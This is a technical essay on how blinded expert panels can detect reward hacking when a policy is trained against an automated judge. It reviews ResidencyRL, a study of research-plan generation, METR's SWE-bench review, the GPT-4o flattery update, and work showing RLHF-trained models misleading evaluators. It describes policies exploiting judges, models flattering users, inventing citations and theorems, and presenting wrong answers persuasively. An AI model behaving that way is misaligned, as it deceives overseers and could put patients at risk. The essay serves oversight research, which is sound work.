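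Once a policy has learned to exploit the judge, the judge saves fewer expert grades. At the third checkpoint, the policy wins 75% of pairs when the judge grades them and 57% when physicians do, so the two must disagree on at least 18% of pairs. Their correlation therefore can't exceed about 0.66, which caps the saving at 44%, and any disagreement beyond that 18% would reduce the saving further. A developer who plans for large savings may run short of expert grades when they matter most, in the rounds where the policy exploits the judge.

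### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can do better than halve the number of expert grades. In their notation, $b$ is the share of outputs that are truly good and $AG$ is how often the judge's verdict matches the true one. The theorem is

$$0.5 \le AG \le b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le 0.5$$

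If a judge makes 10 mistakes on 100 answers, 90 of which are safe, then at best it rejects all 10 unsafe answers along with 10 safe ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44, and the saving is 44%. If the judge's mistakes are instead to accept all 10 unsafe answers, it accepts everything and gives the evaluators no information, even though it is right 90% of the time.

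The proof assumes that every verdict is pass or fail, that experts grade a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and estimates the judge's errors only from the data. For judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. They also assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is easier, the limit is looser, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle cut the number of expert grades needed to a quarter.

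In their experiments, the possible savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the saving stayed below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' replies, GPT-4 nearly halved the number of labels needed for some models but never reached half. All these models are from 2024 or earlier. A better judge today might save more on the same tests, but it would also have better models to evaluate.

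How much the theorem matters to a clinical panel depends on the question. If 95% of the policy's answers are safe, the theorem limits any judge that doesn't match the physicians on more than 95% of them. In a comparison with the baseline, $b$ is the policy's win rate. If that is 60%, the theorem doesn't apply to a judge that agrees with physicians on 81% of pairs. But the judge in the earlier example could have agreed with them that often and still had a correlation of only 0.6, which saves 36%. In comparisons, disagreement among the physicians will probably limit the savings before the theorem does.

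Dorner and colleagues suggest splitting the questions into groups, because a judge that is weak overall may be strong on some subjects. They tried this on the 57 subjects of MMLU, but even when a stronger model judged a weaker one, the judge could reduce the number of labels needed by more than half in at most 6 subjects.

Later work has not overturned the result. Chen and colleagues show that $1 - \rho^2$ is the best possible factor for estimating an average from pass-or-fail verdicts, even with unlimited judge scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. A developer who knew in advance that these rates stayed within narrow limits might save more than half of the expert grading, because the theorem assumes evaluators lack this knowledge. But a policy that exploits its judge can push the rates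 outside any limits set at an earlier checkpoint.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Judge scores are cheap enough that the developer should buy plenty of them, but only up to a point. If $M$ is the total number of outputs that the judge scores, the most efficient ratio of judge scores to expert grades is

$$\frac{M}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of an expert grade}}{\text{cost of a judge score}}}$$

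If a physician earns 200 dollars an hour and takes 20 minutes per pair, each expert grade costs about 67 dollars. If a judge score costs 5 cents and has a correlation of 0.6 with the physician's grade, the judge should score about 27 pairs for every one that the physician grades, and scoring hundreds would add almost no precision.

The rest of the budget goes to physicians' time. Suppose the developer can afford 600 hours, or $120,000 in pay. If three physicians graded each of 194 pairs, those hours would cover three checkpoints and leave almost nothing for training or adjudication. The following plan uses the hours better.

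| Use | Pairs graded | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Practice for 20 physicians | – | 30 |
| Three rounds at random times, 250 pairs each, one physician per pair | 750 | 250 |
| A second physician on 50 random pairs in each round | 150 | 50 |
| One triggered round, comparing a suspect checkpoint with the best earlier one | 370 | 123 |
| Final verdict by a separate panel | 300 | 100 |
| Specialist review of answers flagged as unsafe | about 75 | 25 |
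| Reserve | – | 22 |

Most pairs get one expert grader, and 150 get a second to measure agreement between graders. At a correlation of 0.6 with the expert grades, the automated judge's scores reduce the standard error in each scheduled round from 3.2 points to about 2.6, for a few hundred dollars.

The triggered round is large because it has to confirm a decline rather than just detect one. If no signal triggers it, the developer can move its hours to the final panel, provided that this rule was written down before the run. Ali and colleagues would grade more outputs when a confidence interval is too wide to settle a decision, and the reserve allows for a little of that. The developer has to account for these extra looks at the results when planning the risk of a false alarm.

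The plan changes if each comparison takes an hour, because 600 hours would then leave about 530 judgments after practice and reviews. With 200 set aside for the final verdict, the developer could hold three interim rounds of 110 pairs or one of 330. Without an automated judge, each small round would miss a true 60/40 preference more than two times in five, while the large one would miss it about one time in 20. One large round is better if the developer monitors the other checkpoints with automated signals, and it should be held at a random time unless a signal triggers it sooner. But a rubric gap, which those signals may not detect, could then go unnoticed for most of the run.

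## Studies in which blinded experts graded a trained policy

No published study appears to have had a blinded expert panel grade one policy at several points in training. In the two closest studies, experts graded a single checkpoint after training had ended. Both studies used an automated judge's rubric scores as the reward, and experts clearly preferred the trained policy's work to the original model's. That is encouraging for rubric rewards, but a policy that experts prefer may still have received some reward it did not deserve.

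### A clinical agent

*ResidencyRL* describes a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that Google trained to conduct telehealth consultations. The policy questions a simulated patient, then submits a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the whole encounter, and the reward is

$$R = 3 \times \frac{2D + 3M + I + C + N + S}{9} - P$$

where $D$ is the score for diagnosis, $M$ for management, $I$ for history-taking, $C$ for communication, $N$ for the notes and $S$ for conversational style, each between 0 and 1. $P$ is the sum of the penalties, up to 3.

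This reward is harder to inflate by adding content than one that mostly credits an answer for what it includes. A policy that goes from taking no relevant history to taking a complete one gains a third of a point, but it loses 2 points for inventing a clinical finding and 3 for a contraindicated treatment. Long conversations also lose points, from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1 at 40. Without that penalty, the policy asked about every symptom it could, so the researchers had already found and closed one way of exploiting the reward.

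For the physicians' comparison, the researchers sampled 100 of 299 clinician-designed cases and dropped three because of discrepancies in the simulation. The trained policy and the base model used the same instructions and tools, which engineers had tuned on the base model. Board-certified physicians read both encounters for each case, which were labeled Model A and Model B in random order, and gave their preference on a five-point scale for each of eight qualities.

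Overall, the experts preferred the trained policy in 85 of the 97 cases (87.6%) and the base model in 10, with two ties. They favored the trained policy most often for gathering complete information (90.7%), followed by its management plan (75.3%) and its diagnosis (66.0%). With 97 comparisons, there is about an 80% chance of detecting a 64/36 preference. The overall preference was much larger than that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

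The paper does not report how many physicians graded each case or how often they agreed. Every percentage it reports corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 97, which suggests one recorded verdict per case. It also does not report any test of whether the blinding worked. On another benchmark, the trained policy averaged 15.8 turns per consultation and the base model 11.2, so a physician who read several pairs could have learned to recognize the trained policy by its longer consultations.

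The grades don't fully support two of the paper's conclusions. The physicians saw no difference in factual accuracy in 77.3% of cases, and the researchers take this to confirm that training did not increase hallucination. But the physicians judged one model more accurate in only 22 cases, and the base model would have had to win at least 17 of those for a simple sign test to show a significant difference. The average rating does make a large decline in accuracy unlikely, at least as measured by errors the physicians noticed.

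The physicians also rated the two management plans equally safe in 54.6% of cases. The researchers took this as a sign that both models rarely make overt safety errors, but two equally dangerous plans would also be rated equally safe. In a separate test on 200 deliberately difficult patients, the training judge scored the trained policy as missing a red flag in 31.5% of encounters and taking a contraindicated action in 16.5%, compared with 45.5% and 21.5% for the base model. If those scores are roughly right, physicians comparing those encounters would have recorded an improvement even though many of the plans were still unsafe.

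### Could the gains still be reward hacking?

The researchers argue that the gains are not pure reward hacking, because they carried over to new benchmarks and the physicians confirmed them.

The benchmarks are weaker evidence than they look. A judge built on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the follow-up visits and oncology cases, and the same model had supplied the reward. A policy that had learned to get high scores from this judge would probably get them on new cases too. Benchmarks that check a diagnosis against a known answer are less exposed to this. On AgentClinic, which simulates consultations, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one set of cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another. Neither rise was statistically significant, and diagnosis accounts for only two ninths of the clinical score.

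The physicians' preference is much better evidence. They never saw Gemini's scores, yet they preferred the trained policy in 85 of 97 comparisons, which would be hard to explain if the policy had learned only to get high scores from Gemini. This rules out pure reward hacking, but it doesn't show how much of the policy's reward was deserved.

An appendix to *ResidencyRL* comes closer to answering that by comparing the physicians' preferences with an automated judge's scores. The judge scored both models from 1 to 5 on case-specific criteria, and the trained policy led by 0.63 points on average. Its median lead was 0.61 in the cases where physicians preferred it and still 0.31 in the 12 cases where they did not. The researchers conclude that the judge is biased toward the trained policy, probably because the policy was optimized against similar scores during training.

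They may well be right, but these 12 cases don't prove it. Suppose the trained policy is truly better in 95% of cases and a physician picks the better one 90% of the time. Physicians would then not prefer the trained policy in 14% of cases, close to the 12.4% observed, and they would be wrong in about two thirds of those cases. So even an unbiased judge would put the trained policy ahead in most of the 12.

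Having physicians score some encounters on the judge's own criteria would be more informative than converting the judge's scores into wins and losses, and it would also show where the judge scored too high. The conversion would not help much, since a judge has little room to overstate a win rate that is already 87.6%.

The judge also did not detect improvements that physicians noticed. It gave the base model's diagnoses an average of 4.98 out of 5, which left almost no room for a higher score, and gave the trained policy's 5.00. Physicians who compared the same kind of work preferred the trained policy's diagnostic assessment in about two thirds of cases.

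A second group of experts may have found a small exploit. Board-certified oncologists compared the two models blind on 100 cancer consultations and found that the trained policy took more targeted histories and identified red flags earlier. They also faulted it for repeatedly asking several questions in one turn, which might overwhelm a patient who had just learned of a possible cancer. The reward penalizes turns, not questions, so a policy that asks several questions per turn can take a fuller history before the penalty begins.

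One reason to doubt this explanation is that the simulated patients were instructed to answer only the first of several questions, which should have removed any benefit from bundling them. The paper also doesn't report how often the base model bundled questions. Counting the questions per turn at each checkpoint would be an easy way to check whether training made bundling more common.

### Research plans

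Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for research projects. A language model extracted each research goal from a published paper, along with ten criteria that a good plan should meet. The policy was trained on grades from a frozen copy of its untrained self, which scored the plans against those criteria. Plans longer than 750 words lost one point, the most a plan could earn.

The expert evaluation covered only machine learning. Twenty-five experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the trained policy's plans with the untrained model's for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgment. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70.0% of judgments. The trained policy's plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's, where an 8 means a plan is clear and has only minor mistakes.

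The instructions labeled the plans A and B and told the experts that an AI had written both. The researchers don't explain how they ordered the plans or report testing whether experts could recognize the trained policy's style. But they took unusual care to keep annotators from using language models to grade. After catching an annotator doing so in a pilot, they hid instructions in white text in the guidelines. Anyone who pasted the document into a chatbot would give themselves away, for instance by submitting a written justification that contained an odd phrase specified in the hidden text.

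Agreement between the experts seems to have been low. All three agreed on 33 goals, preferring the trained policy on 31 and the untrained model on 2. If each expert had picked the trained policy's plan with a probability of 70%, regardless of the goal, about 37 goals would have had unanimous verdicts, 34 for the trained policy and 3 against. The count therefore appears to show only that the trained policy's plans were better on average, not that the experts agreed about which plans were better.

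This probably understates their agreement, because experts could give both plans the same score, and a single tie prevents a unanimous verdict. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority verdict on 75.3% of goals, with a kappa of 0.44. That much agreement would be very unlikely if the experts' verdicts were mostly noise. Even so, the 70.0% result for the policy as a whole is much more reliable than any single verdict on a particular plan.

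#### Where the experts and the reward disagreed

A disagreement that bears directly on reward exploitation does not show up in the overall preference. Throughout training, the training judge and a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, graded the plans on several general qualities. The experts judged two closely related qualities at the chosen checkpoint.

| Quality | Training judge | Claude-4-Sonnet | Experts who preferred the trained policy |
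|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of money and effort (experts judged feasibility) | Improved | Got worse | 36.4% |
| Specific detail (experts judged how clear the plan was to execute) | Kept improving | Improved until about step 140 | 43.7% |

The first row shows the pattern of reward exploitation. The training judge scored the plans higher and higher on efficiency, while the experts found them less feasible than the untrained model's. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the training judge assessing cost poorly. A developer who had asked experts only which plan was better would have missed the problem, because the trained policy's gains on other criteria outweighed it. The policy won 77.1% of judgments on meeting the requirements and 72.5% on soundness.

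In the second row, the experts also disagreed with the stronger judge, Claude-4-Sonnet. It rated the plans more specific at step 100 than at the start, but the experts found them slightly less clear to carry out. The two questions differ a little, and a plan could plausibly become both more detailed and harder to follow.

#### What the experts never saw

The training judge's overall score rose throughout the run, but the score from Claude-4-Sonnet stopped tracking it after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training judge's score. The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from step 100, so the experts graded a policy that had been selected using an automated judge's scores and came from before the apparent decline.

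The experts graded only at the end, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed the decline or placed it at the same step. They might not have, since Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the experts' majority on only 50.0% of goals when it compared plans in pairs. But it chose the checkpoint using the rubric, which is a different and perhaps easier task.

Goel and colleagues trained a separate policy on medical research goals and had three models compare its plans with the untrained model's. GPT-5-Thinking chose the trained policy's plans in 60.7% of comparisons and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 69.1%, but Claude-4-Sonnet did so in only 28.5%. No medical experts graded these plans, so the disagreement remains unresolved. For machine learning, the same three models chose the trained policy's plans in 51.8% to 80.0% of comparisons, and experts did so in 70.0%.

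Both *ResidencyRL* and the research-plan study penalized length during training, which would have limited the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The penalties may be one reason the experts' verdicts were so favorable, but neither study had experts grade a policy trained without them.

### When experts contradicted the score

In both studies, the experts' overall verdict agreed with the reward. In two other cases, human judgment conflicted with the automated metrics, although neither case involved held-out grading during training.

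SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. An AI system submits a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

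According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* describes the review as blind and puts the share between half and two thirds, depending on the model. The maintainers could only accept a change or request revisions, so some of the changes they didn't accept might have needed only another revision.

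The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which had already passed a real review. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The adjustment keeps strict reviewers from making AI work look worse than it is. But with only 47 human changes, the baseline could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the same model's adjusted score between 42% and 62%.

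The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which could be that the change failed to do its job, broke other code or was poorly written. The last reason is the programming equivalent of a rubric gap, because code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. The tests themselves also have problems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The review shows that experts can score a model's work far lower than automated grading does, even when that grading consists of running tests. It can't show that training caused the difference, because the maintainers reviewed finished models rather than comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning. Those models' rewards may also never have come from the tests. Even a model that had never trained on tests might write code that passes them and still needs work.

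In the other case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. According to the account OpenAI published that May, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from automated evaluations and from trials with some users looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

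The testers were closer to a held-out panel than the users were, because their opinions did not supply the reward. But they tried the new model informally, knew what they were testing, and had no fixed sample of answers or blinded baseline, so they gave OpenAI no number for their unease that it could weigh against the others. The user trials had large samples, but they measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. A developer can overrule an expert panel in the same way if it hasn't decided beforehand how it will respond to a bad grade.

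### The cases compared

| Case | Field | Score being checked | Graders | Blinding | Checkpoints | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResidencyRL* | Telehealth | Training reward from a rubric and an automated judge | Board-certified physicians, 97 cases | Anonymous, random order; no test of the blind reported | One, compared with the base model | Not reported | 87.6% preferred the trained policy |
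| Goel and colleagues | Machine learning research plans | Training reward from a rubric and a frozen copy of the policy | 25 experts, three for each of 100 goals | Plans labeled A and B; little detail | One, compared with the base model | Unanimous on 33 goals | 70.0% preferred the trained policy, but found it less feasible |
| METR | Open-source code | Automated tests, not known to be the reward | Four maintainers, 296 AI changes | Blind, according to LeadDev | None; finished models | Maintainers accepted 68% of human changes merged earlier | About half of the changes that passed would not be merged |
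| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | General conversation | Automated evaluations and user trials | Expert testers | None | One, before release | Not reported | Testers uneasy, metrics favorable, update withdrawn |

The two training studies provide the best evidence that rubric rewards can produce work experts prefer, but they are a selected sample. Their experts graded only policies that the developers already thought were good, and a team whose experts disliked the result would have had less reason to publish it.

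### Why one checkpoint is not enough

An expert grade at a single checkpoint can't show whether or when quality peaked. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a policy a quarter of the way to the peak has about the same gain as one that has gone twice as far as the peak. Experts who compared either policy with the baseline would give roughly the same verdict, although the first needs more training and the second has had too much.

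The physicians' 87.6% preference for the trained policy in *ResidencyRL* might still have been rising when training stopped, or an earlier checkpoint might have done better. The researchers acknowledge that their run was too short to show how far this kind of reward can improve a policy. Labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study did record a decline in preference, but across separately trained policies.

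A study could cover several checkpoints without a larger budget by collecting fewer opinions on each pair. Goel and colleagues spent 225 hours on three opinions about each of 100 pairs. With one opinion per pair, the same hours would have covered three checkpoints, for example those at steps 50, 100 and 150. The standard error at each would have risen from about 2.6 points to 4.6, so a fall of roughly 13 points between two checkpoints would have been just large enough to distinguish from noise. The researchers would have lost their measure of agreement between experts, unless a second expert graded a few of the pairs. But they could have learned whether human experts also saw the plans get worse after step 120.

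## What experts miss, and how to measure it

Falling expert grades can reveal that a policy is getting worse only if the experts notice its errors. Suppose the policy recommends 150 mEq of bicarbonate over 40 minutes instead of four hours, in an otherwise sound answer. A physician who recognizes the dose may overlook the infusion time. The physicians who compared factual accuracy for *ResidencyRL* could likewise report only the errors they noticed.

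Panel sensitivity is the share of exploitative outputs that the panel flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. Nobody appears to have measured either for physicians who grade a policy during training, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of grading.

### A model that learned to persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get worse at spotting a model's errors after the model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its answers. They trained another to write programs for APPS, a set of coding problems.

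For QuALITY, 35 people hired on the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For APPS, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training.

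The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY (from 41.0% to 65.1%) and by 18.3 points on APPS (from 29.6% to 47.9%). The paper is known for these two increases. Evaluators' sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs they rejected, therefore fell from 59% to 35% on QuALITY and from 70% to 52% on APPS, although the models' answers were hardly more accurate than before.

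The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, a wrong answer often came with an argument that contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the invented quotations and statistics looked convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs passed all of them. The students had not become careless, as they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540.

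Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, and in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they argue that faults in the set-up produced much of the effect. The training code cut the QuALITY passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic part of the design.

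The failed replication by Chandna and colleagues covers one of the three training set-ups and does not repeat the human evaluation. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The code there cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for an expert panel, because the evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, whatever the cause, and a reward that cannot check the facts is not unusual. The automated judge is in a similar position on potassium if its rubric never mentions it. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on the true measure of correctness misled people far less often when wrong, as one would expect if the gap in the reward caused the problem.

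### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

These evaluators were hurried, and most were not specialists, but journal reviewers, who are specialists and set their own pace, also miss many errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

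Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall, so a favorable review was weak evidence that the paper was sound.

Some reviewers were much better at finding errors than others. If all of them had the same chance of finding any given error, and found errors independently, the number each found in the first paper would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9. Graders on a clinical panel may vary as much, so evaluators should measure sensitivity for each grader as well as for the panel.

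The reviewers had nine chances to find an error in each paper, whereas a physician grading an answer with a single wrong dose has only one. But that answer may be a few paragraphs long, and an error is easier to find in a short text.

### Experts who grade proofs

Mathematical proofs are a more favorable test, because a grader can in principle check every step. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had four experts grade AI-written proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All four had been members of national olympiad teams or finalists in the selection for them. Two experts independently graded each solution out of seven points.

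The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and most scored below 5%. The prompt told them not to skip important steps, but they, especially o3-mini, often called a decisive step trivial and moved on. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented theorems and references when it was stuck. The graders could not find works that it cited in any of its four attempts at the last problem.

Because graders were free to record anything odd, they also noticed a side effect of training that no marking scheme covered. Training for mathematics often rewards a final answer in a box, and one model correctly found that all even numbers satisfied a problem's condition but boxed only the number 2.

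Automated judges were far worse at grading the same solutions, even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution. Two of the three gave credit for unjustified reasoning and inflated some models' scores by a factor of up to 22. The third, o4-mini, came closer to the experts but favored answers from OpenAI models.

A larger study later the same year found much less difference between people and machines. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with similar backgrounds mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of a test set, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. Most of the contrast with the earlier study is probably because giving a right-or-wrong verdict is easier than awarding partial credit, and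 because GPT-5 is a much newer judge.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% agreement rate that each judge errs on 5% of proofs, assuming that judges err independently and equally often on good and bad proofs. They also report that most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. If all disagreements arose this way, and 57% of the proofs were wrong, as the labels suggest, then each judge missed the error in about 9% of the wrong proofs. The true figure could be higher, because two judges who both miss an error are counted as agreeing.

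Research mathematics is harder to grade. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have not yet published. After the first round, the organizers found some of the AI solutions almost impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that the models make mistakes no human who understood the terms would make (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Specialists' experience of where people tend to go wrong may therefore be a poor guide to where models do.

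*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that at least two specialist referees reviewed each solution in the second round. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned their reports into a test for automated checkers, keeping only the solutions on which the referees agreed. The resulting test contains 24 errors across 16 proofs. This filtering gives cleaner labels but removes the disputed cases, which may include the subtlest errors.

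### What carries over to a clinical panel

| Study | Graders | Time | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, passages | 35 Upwork evaluators | 3 minutes | 59% of wrong answers before training, 35% after |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 students | 10 minutes | 70% of wrong programs before training, 52% after |
| Schroter and colleagues | BMJ reviewers | No short limit | 29–33% of planted major errors |
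| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 olympiad-level judges | Not reported | 91–95% of wrong proofs, if judges err independently |

Expertise alone doesn't explain these differences, since the BMJ reviewers did worse than the hurried students. A better explanation is how much of the checking a grader can do from the page. Most of the proofs were for high-school competition problems, and the judges had official solutions where these existed. The BMJ reviewers had to notice what a paper had left out or done badly, and Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

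A clinical answer is more like the manuscript than the proof. Nothing in the text shows that a dose is wrong or a potassium warning is missing, so the physician has to know it or look it up. A panel of physicians with ten minutes per answer could therefore easily have a sensitivity nearer 50% than 90%, though this is a guess until someone measures it.

The figures from Wen and colleagues are a poor guide to how specialists would perform, but the change would probably be in the same direction. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers for QuALITY, so careful readers could find errors that three-minute readers missed. More time would have restored much of the lost sensitivity on QuALITY because the evidence was in the passage. It would help a physician less if the answer relies on a study that nobody on the panel has read.

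Experts still have some advantages over automated judges. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, reports that people consistently penalize circular reasoning and unstated assumptions. Automated judges often found the same fatal error but gave generous credit anyway. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a judge that gave high scores to proofs with all the sections and lemmas suggested by the rubric, even though the central claim was false. A policy that copies the form of an expert's argument exploits the same weakness, and a person who checks whether the argument works is more likely to notice.

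*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that an automated grader may pick up details that human graders overlook, although the automated grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional solutions. Experts can also overlook errors in problems they wrote themselves. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that after a human review Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

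Comparing people's grades with a judge's doesn't reveal errors that both miss. For example, an answer may cite a real trial that enrolled a different kind of patient, and a physician and a judge who know the trial's name but not its details will both accept it. To measure how often this happens, evaluators need outputs whose flaws they already know.

### Planting exploits

A planted exploit is an output with a known flaw that evaluators mix in with the real ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a careful way to make planted exploits for mathematics. They start from a correct proof, choose a target grade at random, and insert subtle errors that should lower the proof to exactly that grade under the marking scheme. Two experts then grade each proof independently. On the 48 proofs made this way, the experts gave the same grade in 58%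 of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%.

A language model also inserted the errors, criticized its own work and revised it. When experts audited 50 of these proofs, their grades were within one point of the intended grade in 83% of cases. A model can therefore plant errors with little human effort, but an expert has to confirm each one, because about one in six cases was off by more than a point.

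For a clinical panel, the method should be changed so that some planted answers contain a danger that no rubric item covers, because errors tied to the marking scheme can't represent a rubric gap. It is also best to create the planted answers by editing the policy's own, so that length and tone don't reveal which answers were planted.

| Kind of gaming | Planted version of the bicarbonate answer | What could give it away |
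|---|---|---|
| A plausible but wrong dose | 150 mEq over 40 minutes | A later sentence that still mentions four hours |
| A citation that does not support the claim | A real trial, but in patients with a different condition | A reference in a different format |
| A missing hard step | The full calculation of 780 mEq, then 150 with no reason for the reduction | An abrupt join between paragraphs |
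| The form of expert argument | A tidy list of causes and risks, then a dose that doesn't follow from it | Prose that is smoother than the policy's |
| A danger outside the rubric | Low potassium in the patient's results, which the answer ignores | A result that appears only in the planted cases |

A second specialist should confirm that the flaw is real and would matter to the patient. The panel also needs controls, which are sound answers with a harmless edit of similar size. These show how often physicians raise false alarms and whether physicians are reacting to signs of editing. No grader should see both the original and the altered version of an answer. Evaluators must use the same flagging rule, such as one flag or a majority, as they do for real outputs.

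With 50 plants and a sensitivity near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points, so the true value could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 100 plants, the standard error falls to 5 points. But too many plants would be a problem, because physicians who find a flaw in every third answer will start to read more suspiciously than usual. In a round with 300 real outputs, 50 plants and 100 controls, plants would make up a ninth of what the panel reads.

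#### Why invented flaws may be easier to spot

A person who invents a flaw has to guess what will be hard to notice, whereas training reinforces whatever the automated judge fails to penalize. Physicians and the judge often detect the same obvious flaws, so the flaws that remain after training will tend to be harder for physicians to detect too.

Suppose half of a policy's exploits are blatant and half are subtle, and physicians catch 80% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Their sensitivity is 50%. If further training removes four fifths of the blatant exploits, only one in six of the remaining exploits is blatant, and sensitivity drops to 30% even though the physicians are as alert as before. An estimate based on planted exploits with the original mix would still be 50%.

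Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automated detector that searches a model's internal activity for signs that an output is wrong. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary-looking training. The evidence for human reviewers is weaker. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the naturally occurring reporting deficiencies in a group of trials, compared with about 30% of the errors that Schroter and colleagues planted. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because failing to report something is a different fault from doing it badly.

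The best exploits to plant are ones the policy produced itself, because nobody has to imagine the flaws. Evaluators can take a random sample of, say, 100 outputs and have subspecialists spend an hour or two on each, with access to every source. If the subspecialists find 20 exploits, evaluators can give these to members of the ordinary panel who have not seen them. This is expensive, and 20 exploits give only a rough estimate of the panel's sensitivity. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because the test leaves out any exploits the subspecialists missed.

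### From flagged outputs to exploitative ones

The formula that corrects an automated judge's verdicts also works for a panel's flags. Let $\pi$ be the true share of exploitative outputs, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The flagged share is then

$$f = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

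$$\hat\pi = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose physicians flag 14% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated share of exploitative outputs is $(0.14 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.50 + 0.95 - 1)$, or $0.09/0.45$, which is 20%. Of every 100 outputs, 20 are exploitative, and the physicians flag 10 of those and 4 of the 80 sound ones.

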